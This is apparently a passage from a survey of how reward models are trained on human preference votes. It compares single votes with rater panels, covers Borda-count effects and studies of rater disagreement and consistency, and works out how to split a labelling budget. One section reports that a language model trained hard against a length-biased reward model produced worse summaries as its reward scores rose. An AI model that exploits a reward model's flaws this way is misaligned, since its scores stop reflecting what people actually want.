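A much simpler calculation shows the same trade-off. Raters prefer the worked examples discussed earlier 60 percent of the time on average, but the share varies between comparisons because an example suits some questions better than others. The calculation assumes that this share has a variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

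The developer wants to estimate the 60 percent and has money for 3,000 votes. A single vote on a random comparison has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.04 comes from differences between comparisons and the remaining 0.20 from differences between votes on the same comparison. With 3,000 comparisons judged once, the variance of the average is

0.24/3,000 = 0.000080.

With 1,000 comparisons judged three times, the extra votes average out only the second part:

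(0.04 + 0.20/3)/1,000 = 0.000107.

That is 33 percent more variance for the same number of votes. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect and write it as

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same item, here 0.04/0.24 = 1/6. Two people who judge the same comparison react to the same example, so the second vote partly repeats the first.

Three thousand votes on one feature (own calculations):

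| Votes per comparison | Comparisons | Design effect | Standard error, in percentage points | Equivalent number of single votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 600 | 1.67 | 1.15 | 1,800 |

Even unlimited votes on the 1,000 comparisons would be worth no more than 6,000 single votes, because the differences between comparisons would remain.

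The loss of precision hardly matters for a common feature, because any of these standard errors is far too small to hide a preference of 60 percent. It matters more for rare features. If only one comparison in a hundred involves a worked example, the developer has 30 votes on the feature. Those votes favor the example about 86 percent of the time if they are spread over 30 comparisons, and about 83 percent of the time if they come from panels of three on ten comparisons. The difference is modest, and it assumes that the extra comparisons are free.

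### Combining the prediction with votes on one comparison

Sometimes the developer needs a verdict on one particular comparison and has both the model's prediction and a few votes. The two can be combined by treating the prediction as a number of imaginary votes, much as Berend and Kontorovich did with a rater's record. If the shares follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, that number is

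1/ρ − 1,

which is five in the example. The prediction of 0.6 therefore counts as three votes for the response with the example and two against.

After one real vote against the example, the estimated share is 3/6 = 0.5. After three votes against it, the share is 3/8 = 0.375, and the verdict changes. If the panel splits two to one against the example, the estimate is 4/8, which is a tie. So a panel of three overturns the model's prediction only if it is unanimous.

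In this example, the model's prediction alone agrees with most raters on 69 percent of comparisons, as does a single vote alone. The majority of three votes agrees with most raters on 75 percent. Adding the prediction to a single vote doesn't raise the 69 percent, but it separates reliable verdicts from doubtful ones. When the vote matches the prediction, the verdict agrees with most raters 81 percent of the time. When the two differ, it agrees only half the time, and the developer might want to ask another rater.

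The prediction is more informative when the model leaves less variation unexplained. If the variance between comparisons were 0.08, the prediction would be as informative as two votes, and if it were 0.01, as informative as 23. A reward model with better features therefore reduces the need for panels. The calculation assumes that the model has learned the average of 0.6 precisely, which takes many votes on similar comparisons.

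Ordinary reward-model training does not compute this combined estimate, so a developer who wants it has to compute it separately. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the votes together. How much one vote changes the model's prediction for its own comparison therefore depends on how easily the network can fit that comparison as a special case.

### How many votes a rule needs

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies the problem without assuming any particular model of raters. It considers a population with opinions on too many issues to ask everyone about each one. A developer draws random pairs of one person and one issue and records the person's opinion on it. The resulting data closely resemble a preference dataset with one vote per comparison. The developer then chooses, from a fixed set of rules, the one that matches the most recorded votes. Each rule gives a verdict on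 every issue, including those nobody voted on.

Qiu measures a rule by the share of the population that agrees with its verdict, averaged over issues. The number of votes that guarantees a good choice depends on how flexible the allowed rules are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis: the largest number of issues on which the allowed rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. If the VC dimension is D, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule comes within 2ε of the best allowed rule, provided that the number of votes is at least

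(c/ε²) × D × (ln D + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

for some constant c that the theorem does not specify.

The number of issues doesn't appear in this formula. A score that is a weighted sum of 100 features has a VC dimension of 100, whether there are a thousand comparisons or a billion. If the rules can give any combination of verdicts, votes on one issue give no information about another. Qiu's bound for this case grows in proportion to the number of issues, so pooling doesn't reduce the number of votes needed.

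Because c is unknown, the bound shows how the required number of votes grows, but not whether 50,000 are enough. It is also of little practical use for a large neural network, which can fit almost any set of votes. Such networks often generalize well anyway, for reasons the VC dimension doesn't capture.

More importantly, the guarantee concerns an average over issues. Suppose a rule falls short of the best one by two percentage points. It could go against the majority on 2 percent of all issues if everybody agrees on those, or on 10 percent if people split 60 to 40 on them. The bound doesn't identify these issues. Qiu's measure is agreement with the population, so a rule that repeats a popular mistake scores well.

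### The 2020 reward model against one rater and several

The summarization project directly compares pooled votes with panels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes reward models of seven sizes trained on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human.

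An appendix to the paper gives agreement rates for pairs of summaries written by one of the project's smaller models. The combined verdicts come from at least three raters.

| Judge | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 77.7% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Combined verdict of several raters | 74.4% | 84.4% |

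The reward model did about as well as one rater and probably worse than several. The standard errors are between two and four points, so the six-point gap in the last column is only suggestive. A smaller reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with researchers 72.2 percent of the time, less often than a single rater did.

Although the model was trained on tens of thousands of votes, it is no better than one person. If it had learned exactly what most raters prefer in every case, it would have matched the large panel. One plausible explanation is that it gains accuracy by averaging out individual raters' mistakes but loses about as much by missing details that a human reader notices.

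At 1.1 points per doubling, tripling the data adds 1.7 points. If the trend continued, the developer would need about ten times as much data to close the 3.6-point gap between the reward model and the panel in the first column. But the reward model can judge any number of new summaries at little cost, while the panel's advantage applies only to comparisons that people have read. The researchers didn't train a reward model on panels of three, so the figures don't show how much it would have gained from better votes.

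The clearest evidence of pooling is that the model learned something general about good summaries from votes on one kind of text. All its training votes concerned Reddit posts, and about two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships. On summaries of news articles, it still agreed with raters 66.5 percent of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9 percent).

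### Missed features and shared mistakes

Pooling can fail badly when the model lacks a feature. Suppose all the variation in the worked-example case comes from the type of question. On requests for advice, 80 percent of raters prefer the response with the example, but on simple factual questions only 40 percent do. If the two types are equally common, the average is again 0.6 and the variance 0.04. A reward model that can't distinguish them favors the example everywhere, so it disagrees with most raters on half of all comparisons. A single vote matches the majority of raters 70 percent of the time, and a panel of three does so 77 percent of the time. A model that can distinguish the two types, and has enough votes on each, matches the majority every time.

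The best reply to this objection is that large language models are good at detecting such distinctions. In the summarization project, researchers added the question "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories. The question suits a request for advice but not a funny confession. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher 66 percent of the time, while the larger one did so only about 25 percent of the time. Greater size doesn't help when the deciding fact, such as whether a quoted date is correct, is missing from the text and the model hasn't learned it.

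Rater mistakes that depend on a feature of the response, such as its length, are harder to deal with, because pooling more votes makes the reward model more likely to repeat them. Suppose the shorter response is better in some class of comparisons, but raters choose it only 45 percent of the time. If a reward model pools a thousand such votes, its chance of favoring the shorter response is less than one in a thousand.

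*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested reward models on summaries that people had improved through small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version to the original 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6 percent of the time. The model had learned to prefer longer summaries, and it applied that preference even where people did not.

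Training a language model to maximize the reward model's scores amplifies such mistakes, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. In one experiment, light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

Panels of three would not have prevented this if the raters shared the bias. Pooling does have the advantage that a bias running through thousands of votes is easier to find than scattered individual errors. A developer who finds it can correct for length or rewrite the instructions, but finding it requires some judgments from outside the biased votes, such as the edited summaries.

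### When the pooled score contradicts the majority

A reward model can also rank two responses against the preference of most raters even when every vote is sincere and the model has ample data. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Then 60 percent prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If every pair gets the same large number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.31 points above A. The reward model then predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, although 60 percent prefer A to B.

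This happens because each response has only one score, which has to fit all its comparisons. B wins every comparison with C, and this also raises its score relative to A's. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the general result that the scores rank responses by their Borda count. This old voting rule adds up a candidate's vote shares against each of the others. B gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

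*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) is about "hidden context", its term for influences on the votes that are missing from the model's data. In the example, the hidden context is which of the two groups a rater belongs to. A model given this information could predict every vote. Without it, the model has to fit one set of scores to two groups that want different things.

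It is debatable whether B is the wrong winner. Nobody ranks B last, whereas 40 percent of people rank A last, so a developer who wants to avoid bad responses might well choose B. But someone who trusts majorities because of Condorcet's theorem can't assume that a reward model will favor the response the majority prefers. If all raters follow one Bradley-Terry model, the conflict doesn't arise, because the response with the higher score also wins the majority.

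Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses, which they take to be normal practice. They prove that if one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model gives it the highest score. If the votes rank all the responses without cycles, the model reproduces that ranking. They suggest that this helps to explain why RLHF works, but they call the agreement "largely incidental" because it results from developers' unwillingness to pay for a second rater.

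The theorem's guarantee is limited because the majority on each pair is one person's vote. The reward model agrees with the votes in the dataset, but those votes often disagree with the population. Suppose three people drawn at random from the population each judge a different pair among A, B and C. The response that most people prefer, A, wins both its comparisons only 36 percent of the time, while B wins both of its own 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the votes form a cycle and all three scores are equal.

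The proof also gives each response its own freely adjustable score, which rules out pooling. If the model instead scores responses by type, and a thousand prompts each have one response of type A, one of type B and one of type C, then the single votes across these prompts add up to the population's shares of 60, 60 and 100 percent. The model again follows the Borda count and ranks B first, even though no pair of responses has more than one vote.

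For developers who collect several votes per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority verdict instead of the separate votes. The scores then rank responses by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule, and A comes first when the votes come from the whole population. Cheng and colleagues instead advise keeping every vote if the model is correct, since this gives better estimates when one set of scores fits everybody. When no single set fits everybody, training on majority verdicts preserves the winner of each pair.

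Small panels offer only weak protection, though. If three random people judge each pair, the majority favors A over B with probability 0.648, and A over C with the same probability. A wins both comparisons 42 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when one person judges each pair.

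## What one vote per comparison cannot show, 2023 to 2026

A developer who collects one vote per comparison never sees raters disagree. A dataset where every comparison is tricky looks the same as one that mixes obvious choices with ones that are impossible to call. A second vote shows whether two raters agree, though it doesn't make the verdict more accurate if a coin flip settles ties. From 2023 on, several research groups used the few datasets with repeated votes to study what disagreement means and what a reward model should learn from it.

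### Two datasets that look alike

Suppose that in one dataset, raters pick the better response with probability 0.7 on every comparison. In a second dataset, they do so with probability 0.9 on half of the comparisons and 0.5 on the other half. With one vote per comparison, 70 percent of the votes are right in both datasets, and the guesses can't be identified. But larger panels would help much more in the first dataset.

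Two votes per comparison are enough to distinguish the datasets. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 in the uniform dataset. In the mixed dataset it is 0.82 on the easy half and 0.5 on the hard half, or 0.66 overall. If two raters judge each of 400 comparisons, the agreement rate has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the eight-point gap is easy to detect.

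This works because the example fixes average competence at 0.7. A developer without an answer key doesn't know the average, and an agreement rate of 0.66 also fits a dataset in which competence is 0.78 on every comparison. A third vote doesn't help distinguish these cases. Two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Both rates depend only on the average of p(1 − p) over the dataset, so the second can be calculated from the first. A fourth vote does help, because four votes can split two to two, which happens on 21 percent of comparisons in the mixed dataset and on 17 percent if competence is 0.78 everywhere. The developer would need roughly a thousand comparisons with four votes each to be fairly sure which case applies.

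A reward model can sometimes replace the extra votes. If the easy comparisons share a feature that it can detect, such as one response being in the wrong language, single votes on them will mostly favor the same side. Without a shared feature like this, the developer can't tell how good the reward model is. A model that always gives the better response a probability of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21 on single votes in both datasets. That is the lowest error possible in the uniform dataset, but a model that identified the easy comparisons in the mixed dataset would get 0.17.

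*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that a model's measured squared error exceeds its true squared error by the average of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share of the population that prefers the first response and n is the number of raters who judge each comparison. Because this excess is the same for every model, single votes can show which of two models predicts people's choices better, but not how far either is from perfect.

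### Training on comparisons that people agree about

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether developers should prefer comparisons with high agreement. They used the Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected for its 2020 project and kept only comparisons with more than one rater, a few of which had many more. For a post about a road trip, 22 raters split 11 to 11 between two summaries. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. If competence on that second comparison were 0.7, all 22 would pick the better summary only about four times in 10,000, so competence must have been much higher. With one vote each, the two comparisons would have looked equally certain in the dataset.

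Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement like that in the original data, and one was a random sample. The reward model trained on the set with the range of agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst.

The models also learned somewhat different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared their scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The model trained on a range of agreement levels matched the experts most closely on coherence and relevance, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.74. The high-agreement model did best on factual consistency, at 0.75. When the researchers used each reward model to train a small summarizer, the model trained on the range again gave the best results, and the low-agreement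 model gave the worst.

Their explanation is that people agree when one summary is much better than the other, and that a model shown only such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. They suggest that developers could generate and label the easy pairs automatically and save human raters for the difficult ones.

The advantage of a range over a random sample is doubtful. Few comparisons had repeated votes, so the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the range set, as Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge. The test comparisons were also a random sample, which favors training sets with a similar mix. The failure of the low-agreement set is more convincing, since labels are nearly random on comparisons that split people evenly. A developer with one vote per comparison can't use the votes to identify and avoid such comparisons.

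### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can mean that raters made mistakes or that they wanted different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, which has four votes per comparison, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. HelpSteer2's developers had left comparisons with strong disagreement out of the first release, so the researchers put them back.

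A comparison counts as divided here if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and a one-point difference counts as a slight preference. Raters were divided on 39 percent of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11 percent of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

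These percentages alone don't show that people have different tastes. If ties were not allowed, four independent raters with a competence of 0.88 would disagree on about 39 percent of comparisons just by making mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues therefore read the comparisons on which raters disagreed themselves. They drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 examples per dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new examples from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one comparison.

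Common causes of disagreement, as a share of divided comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

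In MultiPref, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In HelpSteer2, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server, and the other imitated its command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference rather than error. Their examples make this plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The labels record what the researchers thought had divided the raters, and the three labelers agreed only moderately. Raters also agree on many pairs of responses that differ in length or format, so finding such a difference in a divided pair doesn't prove that it caused the division. A rater who overlooks an error in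 the longer response may cast the same vote as one who prefers long responses.

Whatever the cause, ordinary reward models did not reliably separate comparisons that divided raters from those on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons. One model, trained on combined judgments to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, put the two responses 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most of them called it a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34 points, almost as large as when they agreed. Training on every vote separately did not fix this.

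AI systems that judge responses in place of people behaved similarly. The judge in the study named a winner on 73 percent of the MultiPref comparisons on which raters agreed and on 74 percent of the divided ones. Naming a winner in disputed cases can penalize a developer who chose a consistent policy for them. Of the 50 most divisive prompts in one benchmark, 21 paired a response that complied with one that refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the one that complied every time.

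### Learning from vote shares

If disagreement contains information, a reward model could be trained to predict it. Zhang and colleagues trained models that give each response a mean score and a variance, with a large variance meaning that people disagree about the response. These models picked the preferred response about as often as ordinary reward models did. The researchers also tested how well the models detected strong disagreement. They paired a comparison that divided people with one on which people agreed, and measured how often the model ranked the first as more divisive. Ordinary reward models did so 40 to 49 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The new models reached 62 percent on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and a related model that predicts the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 65 percent.

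That is a real improvement, but detection is still far from reliable. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a model is cheaper than collecting several votes on every comparison. The model still had to learn from comparisons with several votes, so a developer would need fewer panels, but would still need some.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward models. Each model votes for one response in every comparison, and the aim is for their weighted votes to match people's. If 70 percent of raters prefer A, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should vote for A. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later model learns from the error that remains. A developer could then train one language model per reward model and offer users a range of answers.

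On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always predicts the majority choice. Such a model is easy to beat because it treats a 70–30 split as unanimous. A single Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 70–30 split, but the benchmark does not include one.

The vote shares are rough, and three raters can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If all three toss coins, the average share on the majority side is 75 percent, so small panels make people look more decided than they are. This sampling noise adds the same amount to every model's expected error, so training on vote shares still works with enough comparisons.

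*ResponseRank* uses rater agreement to train the reward model on how strong a preference is. On MultiPref, it takes the direction of each preference from one sampled vote and the strength from how far all four raters agreed. The reward model learns to put the two responses further apart where agreement is higher. Its score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models on new kinds of data, rose from 52.6 to 55.6 percent. It matched the ordinary model with about 30 percent fewer comparisons.

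The method needed only 70 percent as many comparisons but 2.8 times as many votes, because measuring agreement took four votes per comparison. A simpler method, which uses the measured agreement or the average opinion directly as the target probability, gave no significant improvement. This counts slightly against the theory that separate votes contain more information than a single verdict, although the experiment covered only one dataset of about 10,000 comparisons.

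### People who waver and people who disagree

If each person votes once on a comparison, even a large panel cannot show whether individual raters waver or hold firm but opposing views. Suppose 70 percent of the votes go to A. Everyone might lean toward A but pick B three times in ten, or 70 percent of people might always choose A and the other 30 percent always choose B. In both cases, a new rater drawn at random votes for A with probability 0.7, so adding raters cannot tell the two cases apart. Asking the same people again can, because raters who waver would repeat their answer 58 percent of the time, while raters with firm views would always repeat it.

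The difference matters to a developer who cares how strongly people feel. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer A by 1.37 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and choose it 80 percent of the time. The remaining quarter prefer B by 5 points and almost always choose it. A receives 60 percent of the votes, the same share as if everyone preferred A by 0.41 points. Yet the average score across all raters favors B by 0.22 points, because the minority's preference is much stronger.

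*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous votes, even with unlimited data. In the example, asking the same raters again would help distinguish the two populations, because members of the divided population would repeat their answers 75 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if everyone had the same mild preference.

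Shirali and colleagues found that a developer can improve training by knowing which votes came from the same person, even if those votes are on different comparisons. A model trained on these linked votes predicts how one person's choices go together, which gives an estimate of how much people differ on each comparison. The developer then uses the estimate to make an approximate correction to direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model.

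To learn the average exactly, the developer needs a vote from every type of person on each comparison, and the method in the paper then uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly and learns the average exactly must discard the comparisons on which types disagree. A developer who knows the types can instead train one reward model for each type and average their scores.

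A test of the idea used three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous votes matched the average preference in 89.6 percent of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels did so in 93.9 percent. Each unanimous label required at least three votes, so the test doesn't show that unanimous labels would give better results than anonymous votes on the same budget.

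Recording which rater cast each vote is much cheaper than adding raters, because most raters already judge many comparisons. In the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the median rater judged 67.

Fewer studies ask the same rater the same question twice. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) came close. Two graduate students judged each of 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset in two formats at different times. In one format they chose between the responses, with "no preference" as an option, and in the other they scored each response from 1 to 5. A student's choice matched the preference implied by that student's own scores 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different students made the same choice (59 percent).

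So people agreed with themselves hardly more often than with somebody else, which suggests a lot of wavering. The change of format probably exaggerates this, since two equal scores count as no preference even if the student would have picked a winner when asked. Few comparisons caused large disagreements in both formats. But with only two raters, a large disagreement may be due to chance, so we should expect some of this lack of overlap.

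Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found cases in which the same person scored almost the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated on a 100-point scale, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers think people often have no opinion to report, particularly about content this bland, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

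They also studied the ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that such inconsistency doesn't average out. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, compared with 11 when using only the less consistent half.

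In this part of the study, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency without repeating questions. They classed a rater as inconsistent if the rater's scores varied a lot among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they varied in general. A careful rater who distinguishes mild from serious requests within a theme would also look inconsistent by this measure. The changed verdicts show that a panel's majority can depend on which raters the developer keeps, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would improve a reward model.

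Real repeats need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 percent of their items again, with at least 20 others in between so that they don't remember their answers. At 50 cents per judgment, 500 repeats would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who guesses but leaves an error of about ten percentage points in the estimate of a rater's consistency. Repeats won't reveal a rater who misreads the instructions the same way every time. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, both can be perfectly consistent and still disagree.

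### Two readings of a two-to-one split

When three raters split two to one, the dissenter may have made a mistake. In that case one response is better, the majority is the best guess, and more raters would make the verdict more reliable. But the dissenter may instead belong to a large group with different preferences. Then there is no right answer, and a bigger panel would only measure the size of that group more precisely.

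A two-to-one split is weak evidence for either reading. Suppose half the comparisons in a dataset have a right answer, which each rater finds with probability 0.7, and the population is evenly divided on the other half. Three raters split two to one on 75 percent of the divided comparisons and on 63 percent of those with a right answer.

Chance that a comparison is divided, starting from 50 percent (own calculations):

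| Competence where a right answer exists | After a two-to-one split | After a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 26% |

If raters have a competence of 0.7 on comparisons that have a right answer, three votes barely change the odds that a given comparison has none. A split is informative only when raters are very accurate, because such raters seldom disagree when there is a right answer. At a competence of 0.7, even the 11-to-11 vote on the road-trip summaries would raise the chance that there is no right answer to only 87 percent. An even vote also need not mean that people want different things, since they may see no difference between two equally good summaries.

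Looking at the whole dataset doesn't help much if each comparison has only three votes. In the example with a competence of 0.7, panels split on 69 percent of all comparisons. They would split just as often if every comparison had a right answer and raters had a competence of 0.64 on all of them. If the population is firmly divided 70 to 30 instead of evenly, votes from different people look exactly like those of raters who each find a right answer 70 percent of the time.

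If two raters warn against mixing bleach and ammonia and the third recommends it, the third is wrong, but if two prefer the short answer about necklaces and the third prefers the long one, nobody is wrong. The dataset records both comparisons as two votes to one. Other evidence can distinguish a mistake from a difference in taste. A developer can ask the dissenter the same question again later, or ask for a reason. Discussion settled most of the OpenAI researchers' disagreements about summaries in 2020, but it would probably do less for the necklace answers, because a person who wants a short reply hasn't overlooked anything.

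## Dividing a budget between more items and more raters, 2021 to 2026

With a budget of 3,000 votes, one vote per comparison measured a preference for worked examples more precisely than panels of three did, but that calculation assumed that new comparisons were free. In the relabeling experiments of 2008 to 2018, the better choice depended on the classifier, the labelers and the price of a new item. Most budget experiments since 2021 have instead concerned test sets, where the votes are used to find out which of two systems is better. Their recommendations range from one rater per item to several hundred, largely because the researchers wanted different things from the votes.

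### What a new item costs

Suppose it costs c to prepare a comparison, by finding or writing the prompt and generating two responses, and v to collect each vote on it. The cost of a vote includes reading the responses, since every rater has to read them. A comparison with K votes then costs c + vK, and a budget T pays for N = T/(c + vK) such comparisons.

Suppose also that the developer wants to estimate an average, such as how often raters prefer responses with worked examples. Let A be the variance between items and B the variance of votes within an item. The variance of the estimate is

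(A + B/K)/N = (A + B/K)(c + vK)/T.

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on K. One is AvK, which grows with the panel because larger panels leave money for fewer items. The other is Bc/K, which shrinks as each item gets more votes. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so the best panel size is

K = √(Bc/(Av)).

In the worked example, A was 0.04 and B was 0.20. If preparing an item costs as much as one vote, the best panel size is √5, or about 2.2. If it costs as much as four votes, the best size is about 4.5. If items are free, the formula gives zero, but each item needs at least one vote, so the best size is one.

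Extra variance compared with the best whole panel size, for the same budget (own calculations):

| Votes per item | Items are free | An item costs one vote | An item costs four votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best | 14% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | best | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% | best (tied with four) |

One vote per item is best until preparing an item costs 0.4 times as much as a vote. A developer who takes prompts from a chat log and lets a model write both responses probably spends less than that per item. But if an expert takes half an hour to write a hard problem, and other experts need ten minutes each to compare two solutions, an item costs as much as three votes and the best panel has about four members. Panels of three are a reasonable compromise when the developer is unsure of the costs, since they are close to the best size in both of the table's last two columns.

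The best panel size depends as much on the ratio of B to A as on the prices. If comparisons differed more from one another, with A at 0.08 and B at 0.16, the best size at equal costs would drop from 2.2 to 1.4.

### Comparing two systems

Guidelines for human evaluation used to recommend at least two raters per item. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) tested this advice on pairs of text generators. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one sentence from each generator and picked the one that sounded more natural. The researchers collected ten votes on each of 500 sentence pairs per experiment, then drew from these votes to imitate different panel sizes. They counted how many votes each panel size needed before one generator's lead was unlikely to be due to chance. They also ran simulations with artificial workers.

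Average number of votes needed to name the better generator with 99.9 percent confidence, according to Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues:

| Raters per item | Simulation, easiest case | Simulation, hardest case | Real workers, first run | Real workers, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 338 | 4,491 | 356 | 281 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 461 | 6,729 | 519 | 430 |
| Five | 722 | 10,850 | 671 | 668 |
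| Seven | 866 | 13,302 | 823 | 954 |

Single votes needed the least effort throughout. The formula for three raters shows why. If workers prefer generator A's sentence 55 percent of the time, a majority of three prefers it 57.5 percent of the time, so A's lead over an even split grows by a factor of 1.5. The number of verdicts needed falls with the square of the lead, here by a factor of 2.25, but each verdict takes three votes. If raters are independent and pairs are equally hard, full panels of three therefore need at least a third more votes than single raters.

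The stopping rule also favored single votes, because it counted a unanimous panel of seven as one verdict. When the generators differed greatly, the rule needed at least ten verdicts to reach 99 percent confidence, even if all of them agreed. Reaching that level took 70 votes with panels of seven and an average of 11 with single workers.

In the first run with real workers, 20 percent of the single-vote trials used up all 500 pairs without reaching 99.9 percent confidence, while the panels always reached it. The average of 356 votes probably leaves out the failed trials. Developers who can't get more items can still learn something by buying more votes on the ones they have.

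*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for machine translation. It measured how often repeating an evaluation would produce the same ranking of translation systems. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

### When the spread of opinion matters

Other researchers wanted to know how closely a system matches the whole range of human answers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated two models and compared both with human ratings. Adding ratings per item helped more than adding items when the measure was the average size of a model's error. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference. Adding items helped more when the measure was the number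 of items on which each model came closer to the human ratings.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended this kind of simulation to answers that fall into categories, such as safe and unsafe. For each simulated item, they drew the share of people who would give each answer, using a distribution fitted to a real dataset. They then drew K human answers and K answers from each of two models. Model A gave each answer with the same probability as people did, and model B mixed in random noise. They varied the number of items and raters to find the smallest total number of ratings that showed A to be better. This budget counted only ratings, not the cost of obtaining items.

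One of their datasets was DICES, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Few datasets have so many votes per item.

Smallest budget that detected the difference at the 5 percent level when B contained 30 percent noise, and the best number of raters per item at that budget, according to Pandita and colleagues:

| Dataset | Comparing majority answers | Comparing shares of answers |
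|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 rater | 500 ratings, 80 raters |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 rater | 1,000 ratings, 120 raters |
| Offensive texts (D3code) | 2,500 ratings, 2 raters | 1,000 ratings, 140 raters |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 ratings, 1 rater | 250 ratings, 40 raters |
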